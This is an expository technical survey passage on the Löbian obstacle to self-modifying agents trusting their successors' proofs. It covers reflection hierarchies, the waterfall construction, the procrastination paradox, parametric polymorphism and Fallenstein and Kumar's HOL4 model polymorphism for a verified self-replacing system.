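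## Agents that must trust their successors (2013 and 2014)

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff gave a formal model of an agent that builds a successor. An agent "tiles" if it can approve another agent of the same kind, which can approve another, and so on. *Seeking collaborators*, a later project description, applies the word to sets of properties, which tile if an agent and a successor that both have them will never modify themselves in a way that changes those properties.

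### The condition for acting

The agent is the cautious one from the first section, which acts only on proofs. Its goal G is now a sentence about the world, and the sentence do(b) means that the action b takes place. If the agent reasons in T, its rule is:

perform b only after finding a proof in T of do(b) → G.

If it finds no proof, it does nothing, which is harmless in the model. Suppose the agent wants to build a successor with the same rule and the same T. The successor's code shows that □(do(b) → G) holds for whatever action b the successor performs. To conclude that G comes about, the agent has to get from □(do(b) → G) to do(b) → G, which uses □φ → φ with do(b) → G as φ.

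By Löb's theorem, T proves this instance of reflection only if it already proves do(b) → G. If T proved the instance for every b, it would also prove do(b) → G for every b, and the successor's rule would permit any action. Adding reflection for T as an axiom doesn't help, because the enlarged theory would need reflection for its own proofs, and a theory with full reflection for itself is inconsistent.

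In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found the same gap in an agent that compares expected utilities. Their agent has a simple fallback policy, which gives a default action for every observation, and a clever program that it does not trust, the suggester. The suggester proposes an action together with a proof that its expected utility is at least that of the default. The agent checks the proof, and takes the default action if the proof is invalid. Suppose the suggester proposes installing a successor with the same design. The proof needs three premises:

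- The value of installing the successor is the average value of what it will do, over all the observations it might make, with a separate term for the case in which the machine breaks down.
- A successor that always used its own fallback policy would do at least as well as the present default.
- Whatever the successor observes, it will do at least as well as its own fallback policy.

The first two premises concern the environment and are often easy to establish. The third is harder, even though the successor leaves its fallback policy only when it has a proof that another action is no worse. T must still infer from the existence of a proof that the action is no worse, which again requires reflection. By Löb's theorem, T could make this inference only if it already proved that no action is worse than the successor's fallback, which would make the fallback the worst of all policies.

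The obstacle also arises without a successor. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* describes an AI that reasons in PA and comes across a theorem prover, also using PA, that displays a lemma the AI could use. The AI can prove that the lemma has a proof in PA, but it cannot infer the lemma from this, so it has to find a proof itself.

*How to cheat Löb's Theorem* mentions a program that accepts itself in a simpler way, by recognising an exact copy of its own source code. This is of little use to an agent trying to improve itself, because the trick doesn't apply to a successor with different code.

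### A line of successors that ends

The reflection sequence from the previous section gives the plainest way round. Let T(0) be PA, and let T(n + 1) be T(n) with the uniform reflection principle for T(n). Consider three agents:

- **A** reasons in T(2), which has an axiom for every instance of reflection for T(1). This covers the proofs of a successor that reasons in T(1), so A can build B.
- **B** reasons in T(1), which has reflection for T(0), so B can build C.
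- **C** reasons in T(0). It can still act on its proofs, but it has no reflection principle for T(0) and cannot approve a copy of itself.

If A had started with T(7), there would have been seven handovers instead of two. Fallenstein and Soares use ZFC as T(0), and note that all the theories T(n) are then consistent if an inaccessible cardinal exists. In that version, C can also approve an agent that uses only finitely many of ZFC's axioms, since ZFC proves reflection for any finite list of them, but this agent is even weaker than C.

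The loss affects what agents know about numbers as well as their ability to build successors. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. The first step replaces every 2 with 3 and subtracts 1, the second replaces every 3 with 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. The numbers usually become enormous, but every Goodstein sequence eventually reaches 0. PA proves this for each starting number separately but cannot prove it for all of them. T(1) can, because PA also proves that each instance has a proof, and reflection lets T(1) conclude that every instance is true. So B knows this general fact but C does not.

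Starting from an infinite ordinal postpones the end of the line of successors but does not prevent it. An agent that reasons in T(ω) has reflection for T(n) for every finite n, but it has to choose one of them for its successor. If it chooses n = 1,000,000, the line has a million handovers left. The line also ends if it starts from any other ordinal, because no sequence of ordinals decreases forever.

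### Chains that go down forever

The sequence of theories need not end. Suppose each theory in an infinite sequence S₀, S₁, S₂, … is PA with the uniform reflection principle for the next one. An agent that uses S₀ could then build one that uses S₁, which could build one that uses S₂, and so on forever. This definition looks circular, since every theory refers to a later one and there is no last one. *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, Stiennon's write-up of a result by Will Sawin with contributions from Fallenstein, shows that exactly one sequence of theories satisfies it.

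Unfortunately the theories are inconsistent. Raising every index in an S₀ proof by one gives a proof in S₁. S₀ can prove this fact, so it proves □₀⊥ → □₁⊥. It also has the axiom □₁⊥ → ⊥. S₀ therefore proves Con(S₀), so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

*Waterfall Truth Predicates* considers the same idea for truth. Tarski's method gives each language a truth predicate for the languages below it. The proposal reverses this order, so that each truth predicate covers sentences containing predicates with higher indices. This resembles Yablo's paradox, an infinite list of sentences, each saying that all the later ones are false. No sentence refers to itself, but there is no consistent way to assign them truth values. The reversed truth predicates imply the inconsistent sequence of theories described above, so they fail too.

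The theorem by Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay, mentioned in the first section, shows that the problem arises even with only consistency statements instead of full reflection. Suppose an algorithm lists theories S₀, S₁, S₂, …, and PA proves that every Sₙ contains PA and proves Con(Sₙ₊₁). Let φ be the sentence "every Sₙ is inconsistent". The following argument works in PA.

1. Suppose that PA proves φ. Then, for every n, PA proves that Sₙ₊₁ is inconsistent, and Sₙ proves this too because it contains PA.
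2. But Sₙ also proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent. So Sₙ is inconsistent.
3. This holds for every n, which is what φ states.

So PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, it proves φ. Since PA proves only true sentences about numbers, all the theories are inconsistent.

The argument assumes that PA proves the general statement about every n. It therefore does not apply to an endless chain in which each theory proves what it should about the next, but PA cannot prove that they all do.

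### The waterfall

Herreshoff found a way to arrange this, which he and Yudkowsky published under the name "waterfall". It needs a formula ψ(n) that PA proves for each number n but not for all n at once. One such formula is

ψ(n): n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC.

If ZFC is consistent, then ψ(n) is true for every n, and PA can confirm any single case by decoding n and checking it. The general statement is Con(ZFC), which PA cannot prove. Let Sₙ now be PA with the axioms

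ψ(n) → ∀x (□ₙ₊₁φ(x) → φ(x)), one for each formula φ(x).

Sₙ proves ψ(n), so it has full reflection for Sₙ₊₁, as an agent needs. The earlier derivation of a contradiction fails because raising all the indices in a proof replaces ψ(n) with ψ(n + 1). To prove that the result is still a proof, S₀ would have to prove that ψ holds for every number.

These theories are consistent. Łełyk and Walsh give the proof for a nearly identical sequence that the logician Albert Visser constructed.

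1. Work in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest code of a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC. Then ψ(n) is false, so the extra axioms of Sₙ have no effect, and Sₙ is just PA.
2. Going back up, Sₙ₋₁ is PA with reflection for PA, and so on. After n steps, S₀ turns out to be T(n). ZFC proves that T(n) is consistent.
3. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, S₀ is consistent. Put the other way round, ZFC proves that if S₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.
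4. Now step outside ZFC. If S₀ had a proof of 0 = 1, ZFC could check that proof, and step 3 would then give it a proof of its own consistency. A consistent ZFC has no such proof, so S₀ is consistent.

The consistency of the other theories follows one at a time. S₀ proves that S₁ is consistent. A consistent theory that contains PA cannot prove a false sentence of the form "for every n, P(n)" with P checkable, because PA would prove the counterexample. So S₁ is consistent, and the same argument applies to S₂ and each theory after it.

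However, every theory in the waterfall proves that ZFC is inconsistent. Löb's theorem also gives a short proof of this. Let λ be the sentence "for every n, Sₙ proves that ZFC is inconsistent". Reasoning in PA, suppose that PA proves λ, and take any n. If ψ(n) is false, then n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, and Sₙ can verify that proof, so Sₙ proves that ZFC is inconsistent. If ψ(n) is true, then Sₙ has reflection for Sₙ₊₁. Sₙ also proves λ, and hence that Sₙ₊₁ proves that ZFC is inconsistent, so by reflection Sₙ proves that ZFC is inconsistent. Either way λ holds for n. So PA proves □λ → λ, and by Löb's theorem PA proves λ.

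So if ZFC is consistent, an agent that uses the waterfall is certain of something false. A different choice of ψ would not help much. Łełyk and Walsh cite a theorem by Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh that no algorithm can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. A theory is 2-consistent if it is consistent with every true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that P(x, y)", with P checkable. A theory that has full reflection for the next one proves that the next one is 2-consistent, and a theory that proves only true sentences is itself 2-consistent. So no algorithm can list an endless sequence of theories that prove only true sentences and in which each has full reflection for the next.

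### A chain of true theories

Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, reported joint work with Paul Christiano that kept ψ but asked for less trust. Here Sₙ is PA with the single axiom

ψ(n) → Con(Sₙ₊₁).

As before, Sₙ proves ψ(n) and therefore Con(Sₙ₊₁). The proof of consistency is the same as for the waterfall, with consistency statements in place of reflection. But now the theories also prove only true sentences about numbers. The one axiom Sₙ adds to PA is true because Sₙ₊₁ is consistent. PA can't prove that every Sₙ proves Con(Sₙ₊₁), so the theorem against uniform chains does not apply.

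For some goals, an agent can trust its successor's proofs if it knows that the successor's theory is consistent. Let G have the form "for every t, P(t)", with P checkable. An example is "at every time t, the world has not been destroyed", if a computer could in principle simulate the world up to any given time. Suppose that Sₙ₊₁ proves do(b) → G but that this is false. Then the successor performs b and the world is destroyed at some time t. PA can prove this by simulating the world up to t, and Sₙ₊₁ contains PA, so Sₙ₊₁ would be inconsistent. Since Sₙ proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent, Sₙ can derive do(b) → G whenever Sₙ₊₁ proves it, which is what the agent needs to approve its successor.

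Fallenstein and Soares extended this to agents that add up rewards over time, if each reward lies between 0 and 1 and later rewards get smaller weights that add up to a finite total. The claim that action a does at least as well as the default compares two infinite sums, but it is equivalent to a statement with the right form: for all M and N, the weighted rewards from a up to time M, plus the most that could still follow, are at least the weighted rewards from the default up to time N. A computer can check this for any given M and N if the rewards, the weights and the total of the weights are all computable fractions.

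The theories in this chain also become weaker, since S₀ proves Con(S₁) and S₁ does not. But Fallenstein pointed out that their proof-theoretic ordinals never increase along the chain. Since ordinals cannot decrease forever, the ordinal stays constant from some point on. An agent that starts far enough down the chain can therefore have any number of successors without a drop in the ordinal. Fallenstein conjectured that every theory in the chain has ordinal ε₀, the same as PA.

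### The procrastination paradox

Restricting the goals, as this construction does, avoids a problem that full trust causes with other goals. In an example from Fallenstein and Soares, the agent's goal is that somebody presses a button at some time, no matter when. At each step it can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons, "Suppose I don't press it now. At the next step, either I press it, or I have a proof that it will get pressed even if I wait. Proofs are reliable, so the button gets pressed either way. So I can wait." The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

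An agent with the waterfall does this. At step n it uses Sₙ, which has full reflection for Sₙ₊₁, so the agent finds the proof and waits. Each Sₙ proves that the button will be pressed at some later time, which is false. Sₙ can prove this falsehood without contradiction because no finite amount of waiting refutes it.

An agent that uses ZFC at every step cannot prove that its later proofs are reliable, so it finds no argument for waiting and falls back on pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the paradox, and warn that a solution to one must not bring back the other.

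The problem disappears if the goal has a deadline, such as pressing the button by step 100. An agent at step 40 may still wait because it trusts its successors. At step 100, however, "if I wait, the button is pressed by step 100" is false, and PA can refute it by calculation. A consistent theory that contains PA therefore cannot prove it, so the agent presses the button. In general, the problem does not arise for goals that, if they fail, fail by some definite time. A consistent theory that contains PA never proves a false sentence of this kind, so even the waterfall is reliable about these goals, although it proves a false statement about ZFC.

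The paradox does not depend on formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares note that it affects a system by Christiano and others that assigns probabilities to sentences instead of proving them. According to *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, it also affects reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracles. One participant in that discussion found the paradox hard to take seriously, because it arises only if the agent can wait forever, and many methods of reasoning fail on infinite problems.

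*Naturalistic trust among AIs* replies to this. We may well live in a finite world, but PA and ZFC can describe infinite ones, and their rules have to be correct there too. If some way of trusting proofs leads to a false conclusion about an infinite world that mathematics can describe, one may be able to turn that scenario into a formal contradiction.

The same essay illustrates this with a story. A young mathematician believes a theorem because she heard it from her thesis advisor, who uses the same standards of proof as she does. The advisor heard it from her own advisor, and so on, in a world whose past has no beginning. Everyone has carefully checked that her advisor accepts only what has been proved, yet nobody has ever proved the theorem. If the mathematicians use PA with full reflection for itself, the story can be made into a proof that this theory is inconsistent. The essay concludes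 that something has to decrease from one link to the next, so that after finitely many links the chain reaches somebody who has an actual proof. In the stratified theories T(n), the strength of the theory decreases. In a suggestion by Nik Weaver that the essay discusses, the number of nested claims that a proof exists decreases.

### A number that goes down at each act of trust

Parametric polymorphism lets an unknown number decrease while the theory stays the same. Fallenstein introduced it in 2012 in *How to cheat Löb's Theorem*, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff included a version in their paper. Add a new symbol κ to the language of PA, to stand for some natural number about which the theory says nothing. Let P be PA in this language with the following axiom for each formula φ(x), which may contain κ:

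κ > 0 → ∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x)[κ := κ − 1]).

Here □ means provability in P itself, and the last part is φ(x) with κ − 1 in place of κ. So if P proves a statement about κ, and κ is not 0, then the same statement holds for κ − 1.

To show that P is consistent, it is enough to find one meaning for κ that makes all the axioms true. In fact they are true whichever number κ stands for, by induction:

- If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because the condition κ > 0 fails.
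- Suppose that all the axioms are true when κ is n. Then everything P proves is also true when κ is n. Now let κ be n + 1. If P proves φ(x), then φ(x) is true with n in place of κ, and n is κ − 1. So the new axioms are true when κ is n + 1.

The axioms need the variable x because an agent has to conclude something about every program that P proves safe, not about one program at a time. An early version allowed only sentences without variables, and Fallenstein then noticed that it did not support the intended argument.

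Now let the agent's rule at time t be to perform b only after finding a proof in P that, if it does so, no disaster will happen in the next κ steps. Suppose that it wants to build a successor with the same rule, which will act at time t + 1, and that the handover itself does no harm. P can prove that this is safe for κ steps:

1. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ > 0, the successor will perform an action only if P proves that the action is safe for κ steps after time t + 1.
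3. By the axiom, the action is safe for κ − 1 steps after time t + 1.
4. The handover takes one step, so no disaster happens in the κ steps after time t.

The successor uses the same theory and the same rule, so it can build another successor by the same argument. To see what these theorems amount to, let κ be 3, and let A, B, C and D act at times 0, 1, 2 and 3. A's trust in the later agents unfolds like this:

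| Agent | Time | Meaning of κ | What the agent's proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | no disaster up to time 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | no disaster up to time 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | no disaster up to time 3 |
| D | 3 | 0 | nothing |

A's guarantee about time 3 rests on B's, which rests on C's, and the chain stops at D, where A needs no guarantee. When B makes its own decision, κ is 3 again, so B's proof covers the time up to 4. The value 3 was arbitrary, since A's theorem is true for every value of κ. With κ = 1,000, it covers the time up to 1,000. From outside P, one can conclude that no disaster ever happens. P cannot prove this, because within P the theorem can be used only for the one unknown κ.

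The method works only for goals that can be divided into time steps in this way. P does not prove κ > 0, since its theorems must also be true when κ is 0. The agent therefore has to handle the case κ = 0 without trusting its successor, which it can do only if its goal is trivially satisfied in that case. "No disaster in the next κ steps" has this property, but "somebody presses the button at some time" does not. Adding κ > 0 to P would make it inconsistent, because the enlarged theory would prove its own consistency from the axiom with ⊥ as φ.

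This restriction also protects the agent from procrastination. But it is odd for an agent to care only about the next κ steps when it knows nothing about κ, and it is unclear what a real agent would take κ to be. Model polymorphism, a 2015 method that its designers implemented in the proof assistant HOL, gives κ a definite meaning.

The name comes from programming languages, where a polymorphic function works at many types. *How to cheat Löb's Theorem* compares P with the identity function applied to itself. Like a level-polymorphic definition, a theorem of P holds for every value of κ, and each use of the axiom gives the theorem with κ lowered by one.

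### Ordinals in place of numbers

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of intelligent agents, proposed a variant in which κ does not depend on time. The agent can query a black box about whether κ > n, for any number n, and the box always returns yes. The agent may perform b once it has queried some n and has a proof in P that κ > n implies do(b) → G. G then no longer has to be divided into steps, but Kosoy agreed with Soares that this lets the agent procrastinate. Kosoy responded by allowing only goals whose failure shows at some definite time.

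The agent in this variant still wrongly expects that some later agent will get the answer no and be unable to build an equally capable successor, because it takes κ to be a finite number. Kosoy tried to correct this by letting κ stand for an ordinal and changing the axioms so that whatever P proves about κ is true of every smaller ordinal. If κ were at least ω, the agent could prove that the line of successors has no end. With κ at least ω + 1, it could also prove that its successor knows this, and with κ at least ω·2, that all its successors do.

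Kosoy later found an error in the proof. Approving a successor replaces κ with κ − 1, which requires κ to have an immediate predecessor. Limit ordinals, such as ω, have none, and the agent cannot know that κ is not a limit ordinal. Replacing ω with a smaller ordinal would mean choosing a finite number, as the agent with T(ω) had to do. Kosoy withdrew the extension, but the error does not affect the version with numbers.

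### Girard's paradox and the Löbian obstacle compared

*How to cheat Löb's Theorem* places the theories T(n) in a long line of hierarchies that people have introduced to avoid diagonal arguments, along with Cantor's infinite sizes and Tarski's truth predicates. Universe levels belong on this list as well. The tree version of the paradox of type-in-type shows most clearly how close the two arguments are. Let ρ be the proposition R ∈ R, where R is the Russell tree. The two halves of that argument established the first line below, and the second is the sentence from the proof of Löb's theorem with ⊥ as φ:

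ρ ↔ (ρ → ⊥)

ψ ↔ (□ψ → ⊥)

The two lines differ only in the □. The first leads directly to a contradiction, as in the paradox of trees. Löb's proof follows the same route, but it gets only from □ψ to □⊥. The remaining step, from □⊥ to ⊥, is an instance of reflection. A theory that trusts all its own proofs has every instance of reflection, so it can drop the □ and is inconsistent for the same reason as a theory with type-in-type.

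The two sentences arise in different ways, though. R exists only if the type of trees belongs to the universe that its own constructor ranges over, which is a condition on size that universe levels rule out.

By contrast, ψ quantifies only over natural numbers, so limiting which types a quantifier covers, as universe levels do, does not remove it. Every theory that can describe its own proofs contains such a sentence. Martin-Löf's theory contains one even with all its levels, and so it still cannot prove itself consistent. The theories T(n) do not remove ψ either. Their reflection levels prevent the last step instead, because T(n) may go from "provable" to "true" only for proofs in lower theories.

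Infinite descent shows the difference. Suppose a type theory had a universe for every integer, with … : U₋₂ : U₋₁ : U₀ : U₁ : …, and could not quantify over levels. This theory is consistent if the ordinary one is, because a proof of ⊥ would mention only finitely many universes, and adding a large enough number to every level would turn it into a proof in the ordinary theory. The descending theories S₀, S₁, S₂, … without ψ are inconsistent, even though any proof in S₀ also uses only finitely many axioms. One of those axioms is about every proof in S₁, including the proofs that rely on S₂, and through them it depends on the whole infinite sequence.

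## A self-replacing system verified with a hierarchy of cardinals (2015)

Parametric polymorphism lets an agent approve successors that use its own theory, but it does not specify what the unknown number κ counts. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) replaced κ with a number of nested inaccessible cardinals. They proved the resulting principle in the HOL4 proof assistant and called the method model polymorphism.

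The idea came from Fallenstein and Soares's report on Vingean reflection for MIRI. In the abstract MIRI published, they expect self-improving AI systems to become far more intelligent than people, so the first version has to reason reliably about later versions that are much more intelligent than it is. They add that they studied agents that use proofs because the usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, does not respect the Vingean principle.

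MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work in HOL4, explains why the project involved programming. Few people had tried to model a proof system inside itself in practice. Fallenstein thought that researchers who worked only on the theory might misjudge where the engineering difficulties would be.

### HOL inside HOL

HOL (higher-order logic) has two basic types, the truth values and an infinite type of individuals called ind. Users can form function types and define new types, such as the natural numbers. A type may contain type variables, but no type has other types as its elements, so HOL has no universes.

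Fallenstein and Kumar distinguish two copies of this logic. Outer HOL is the logic in which HOL4's users prove theorems. Inner HOL is a description of the same logic written in outer HOL, where formulas and proofs are data. For example, the outer term Suc x denotes the number after x, while its inner counterpart is a syntax tree that applies a constant named "Suc" to a variable named "x". ⌜φ⌝ denotes the syntax tree of φ, and □φ now means that ⌜φ⌝ has a proof in inner HOL.

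In earlier work, Kumar and others had given these trees a meaning in terms of sets. They took a type variable μ, whose elements serve as sets, and a relation on μ that serves as membership. They assumed this relation satisfies the axioms for extensionality, subsets, pairs, unions and power sets. Each inner type then stands for a non-empty set in μ, a function type stands for the set of all functions between two such sets, and a term stands for an element of its type. A model of inner HOL is a choice of meanings for its types and constants that makes its axioms true.

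The same group had proved that inner HOL is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true in every model. This theorem falls short of "if φ is provable, then φ" in two ways.

- There may be no models. Inner HOL has an axiom of infinity, so a model requires an infinite set in μ. If outer HOL could prove that some type μ meets all these conditions, it could prove its own consistency.
- Truth in a model is a fact about elements of μ. The constant named "Suc" stands for a set of pairs there, and nothing yet connects this set to the outer function Suc.

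An inaccessible cardinal closes the first gap. Fallenstein and Kumar defined inaccessibility in HOL4 as set theorists do, and proved that if μ has inaccessible size, some relation on μ satisfies all the axioms, including infinity. Any collection of elements of μ that is smaller than μ is then a set in μ.

### Copying outer objects into the model

To close the second gap, they defined a function to_inner, which sends each object of an outer type α to an element of μ that serves as its copy. The function must match the objects of type α one-to-one with the elements of a single set in μ. Any such matching will do, so the copy of the number 3, for example, can be any set.

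Truth values and functions need special treatment because the semantics of inner HOL already fixes what they are. "True" and "false" map to two designated elements. A function f maps to the set that pairs the copy of each input a with the copy of f a.

A program then proves, for a given outer term, that the meaning of its syntax tree in the model is the copy of the term itself. The theorem for Suc x is roughly as follows:

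*Suppose that the inner type of numbers stands for the set of copies of numbers, that "Suc" stands for the copy of Suc, and that "x" stands for the copy of x. Then ⌜Suc x⌝ stands for the copy of Suc x.*

The program builds such theorems from the leaves of the syntax tree up. It can combine the theorems for f and a into one for f a, because the meaning of an application is the meaning of the function applied to the meaning of its input.

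The conditions in the theorem still have to hold in some model. HOL4 users define nearly everything they work with, including numbers and Suc, so a formula may depend on a long list of definitions, which the user supplies. The program repeats each definition in inner HOL and adjusts the model so that the new constant stands for the copy of the outer constant. The adjusted model satisfies the definition because the definition is true in outer HOL and copying preserves its truth.

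According to MIRI, the most important difficulty that was not obvious from the theory came from HOL's polymorphism. A polymorphic constant, such as the function that returns the length of a list, has a separate instance for every type of list element. The program adjusts only the finitely many instances that occur in the formula at hand. It also has to distinguish them in the model. If two types had the same copy, changing a constant's meaning at one type would change it at the other, so to_inner tags each copy to identify its type.

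### Why μ has no copy in μ

The method cannot copy the type μ. A copy would match all the elements of μ one-to-one with the elements of a single set x in μ. But μ also contains the power set of x and all of that power set's elements. Therefore μ has at least as many elements as the power set, which by Cantor's theorem has more elements than x.

HOL has no universes, but μ acts much like one for inner HOL, because every inner type is a set in μ. The type variable α has a copy in μ if α is smaller than μ. Similarly, a type belongs to Uᵢ only if it was built from smaller ingredients. μ is not smaller than itself, so it has a copy only in a model built on a second, larger type, just as Uᵢ belongs to Uᵢ₊₁ and not to itself.

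When a user ignores the limit, a type checker with universe levels rejects the expression. HOL4 has no levels to check, so Fallenstein and Kumar's program still produces a theorem for a formula that mentions μ. The theorem is true, but nobody can use it because its hypothesis, that μ is smaller than μ, is always false.

### From "provable" to "true"

The two parts combine into a reflection principle for any closed formula φ without type variables, assuming that μ is inaccessible and larger than ind.

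1. Suppose that inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝.
2. By the soundness theorem, ⌜φ⌝ is true in every model, including the one that the program adjusted to match outer HOL.
3. In that model, ⌜φ⌝ stands for the copy of φ's truth value.
4. The copy of a truth value is "true" only if the original is. So φ holds.

Fallenstein and Kumar's running example is Safe t v, which can be any formula about two numbers. For a test, they suggest the trivial formula v ≠ t + 1. With v = 0, it holds for every t, because t + 1 is never 0. With v = 1, it fails at t = 0. The program proves the reflection principle in both cases. For the false formula, the principle amounts to the statement that inner HOL has no proof of it.

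They also proved the uniform version, in which v is a variable of outer HOL. A function called quote turns the value of v into a numeral, so one theorem covers the formula's syntax trees for v = 0, v = 1 and so on. This matters for successors because v can then be the code number of a program that nobody has written yet.

### An operating system that replaces itself

Fallenstein and Kumar's example of an application is an operating system that must always satisfy a safety property, such as never overwriting a certain file. It can also replace itself with an updated version.

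A cautious design would accept an update only if there were a proof that the new version is safe until it is itself replaced, and if the new version kept the same replacement mechanism, including the proof checker. To verify this design, one has to show only once that the checker admits only valid proofs and that the conclusions of valid proofs are true. However, no update can improve the replacement mechanism.

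A more general design drops the second condition and requires only a proof that the new version is safe, including any replacement mechanism it has. Verifying this design requires reflection to get from "someone proved the new version safe" to "the new version is safe". If the new version has the same general kind of mechanism, the proof that it is safe also needs reflection, this time inside inner HOL.

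The principle from the previous subsection does not support this second use, because its proof assumes that μ is inaccessible. □ covers only proofs from HOL's ordinary axioms, which do not include that assumption. The first version can therefore accept a successor that has no general replacement mechanism, but not one whose safety proof also relies on reflection.

One might let the first version accept proofs that do assume an inaccessible cardinal, by applying the principle to

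φ := (μ is inaccessible → ψ).

This φ mentions μ, so the program produces the useless theorem with the hypothesis that μ is smaller than μ. Suppose one uses a different type variable ν instead:

φ := (ν is inaccessible → ψ).

The reflection principle now works, but it assumes two inaccessible cardinals, ν < μ, so the outer argument needs one more than the inner proof used. Gödel's theorem makes some such difference unavoidable.

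A self-replacing system could start with a hundred cardinals and give up one with each new version. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, call this descending trust. It is the line of agents with theories T(100), T(99) and so on, which ends after a hundred handovers.

### Counting the cardinals with a variable

To avoid this, Fallenstein and Kumar used a variable for the number of cardinals. They defined LCA t P, for a number t and a collection P, in two clauses:

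- LCA 0 P means that P has at least as many elements as ind.
- LCA (t + 1) P means that P is inaccessible, and that some smaller Q contained in P satisfies LCA t Q.

LCA 1 μ therefore means that μ is inaccessible and large enough to contain ind. LCA 3 μ means that μ is inaccessible and contains a second inaccessible cardinal, which contains a third. These cardinals are all different because Q must be smaller than P.

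The final theorem concerns any formula Safe t v without type variables:

for every v,  □(∀t. LCA t μ → Safe t v) → ∀t. (LCA (t + 1) μ → Safe t v).

The inner proof must work for every number t of cardinals. The conclusion then holds for every t, but requires one more cardinal.

1. Suppose that inner HOL proves ∀t. LCA t μ → Safe t v. Choose a number t and assume LCA (t + 1) μ.
2. Then μ is inaccessible, so inner HOL has a model whose types are sets in μ.
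3. By the definition of LCA, some Q smaller than μ satisfies LCA t Q. Since Q is smaller than μ, it is a set in μ. Let the type variable written "μ" in inner HOL stand for Q. This makes LCA t μ true in the model.
4. By soundness, the formula from step 1 is true in the model. So Safe t v is true there as well.
5. Safe t v contains no type variables, so it means the same inside the model as outside. Therefore it is true.

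Step 3 deals with the earlier problem that μ has no copy. The inner formula can mention μ because μ refers to a smaller set inside the model. The model depends on t, since a different t may require a different Q, and the name "model polymorphism" comes roughly from this dependence.

### The example with three updates

Let Safe t v now mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely through t updates. Safe 0 v covers version v only up to its first replacement. Call the initial system v₀, and suppose that it installs a new version v only after checking a proof in HOL of

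∀t. LCA t μ → Safe t v.  (R)

The aim is to prove the same statement about v₀. One takes the cases t = 0 and t + 1 separately.

- **No updates.** Safe 0 v₀ is a claim about the ordinary behaviour of v₀. Someone has to verify it directly, as for any other program.
- **t + 1 updates.** Assume LCA (t + 1) μ. If v₀ installs v, it has found a proof of (R) for v. By the final theorem, Safe t v. So v₀ is safe until the first update, and whatever replaces it is safe for t more, which gives Safe (t + 1) v₀.

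Assuming one more cardinal thus allows one more update. The result is (R) with v₀ in place of v, which is the same kind of statement that v₀ requires for a replacement. If v₁ has a mechanism like v₀'s, its designer can prove (R) for v₁ in the same way and submit the proof to v₀.

With t = 3, let v₀, v₁, v₂ and v₃ be four successive versions, each approved by this argument. Suppose LCA 3 μ holds.

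| Version | Nested inaccessible cardinals available | What follows from its proof |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ | 3 | safe through three updates |
| v₁ | 2 | safe through two updates |
| v₂ | 1 | safe through one update |
| v₃ | 0 | safe until it is replaced |

The proof about v₁ covers every t, but v₀'s guarantee needs it only for t = 2. By the final theorem, this case comes from a model in which two cardinals remain. Inside that model, the argument for v₁ relies on the proof about v₂ for t = 1, in a smaller model with one cardinal. The last row needs no reflection because Safe 0 v₃ is verified directly.

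This follows the same pattern as the table for κ in the previous section. Again, the systems themselves never get weaker, because each version's own theorem holds for every t.

The system can keep replacing itself because v₀ requires a proof for every t. If v₀ instead required a proof for a fixed number, such as LCA 5 μ → Safe 5 v, the successor could prove its own safety only by requiring the next version's proof to use four cardinals, and the line of successors would eventually end. A proof for every t does not depend on how many cardinals exist, and v₀ does not need that number either.

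Like parametric polymorphism, the method works only for goals that can be divided into steps, so the goal that somebody eventually presses a button cannot replace Safe t v.

### How much the method assumes

The theorem about v₀ guarantees safety through t updates if LCA t μ holds. To conclude that the system is safe however often it replaces itself, one has to assume LCA t μ for every t, which HOL cannot prove. Fallenstein and Kumar note that set theorists can easily construct a model of HOL where this assumption is true if there is a Mahlo cardinal, a kind of inaccessible cardinal κ that has κ inaccessible cardinals below it, among other properties. They say this condition is much stronger than necessary. An inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many others below it is enough, because for each t one can choose as many of the smaller ones as the definition requires.

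People who use type theory with universe levels accept similarly strong assumptions. *Wetzel* (2022), a paper on formalising set theory in higher-order logic, describes the type theories of Rocq and Lean as stronger than any finite number of inaccessible cardinals.

The method probably does not need inaccessible cardinals. Fallenstein and Kumar acknowledge that one inaccessible cardinal is more than a model of HOL requires. They chose it because set theorists have studied it for a long time, which gives some confidence that the assumption is consistent. Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026), in *HOL in HOL*, constructed a model of higher-order logic with infinity and choice in which every type is a set in V(ω + ω), so any one type needs only finitely many power sets of the natural numbers. Their logic has no polymorphism, but they report that Harrison had already noted that V(ω + ω) is enough for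 a polymorphic version.

The argument for the final theorem should therefore also work with V(ω + ω), V(ω + ω + ω) and so on in place of the inaccessible cardinals. ZFC proves that all these sets exist. The outer argument would still need one more of these sets than the inner proof.

If a goal like protecting a file fails, it fails at a definite time. For such a goal, HOL with the assumption LCA t μ only needs to be consistent for each t, and the cardinals do not have to exist. Consistency was enough for some of the agents in the previous section for the same reason.

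### An agent in Botworld

The program that builds the reflective model is about 1,800 lines of ML, the language HOL4 is written in, with around 1,000 lines of supporting proofs. Fallenstein and Kumar did not write an operating system or any other program that replaces itself. In their paper, Safe t v remains a placeholder, and the proof for v₀ is an outline of how such a program would be verified.

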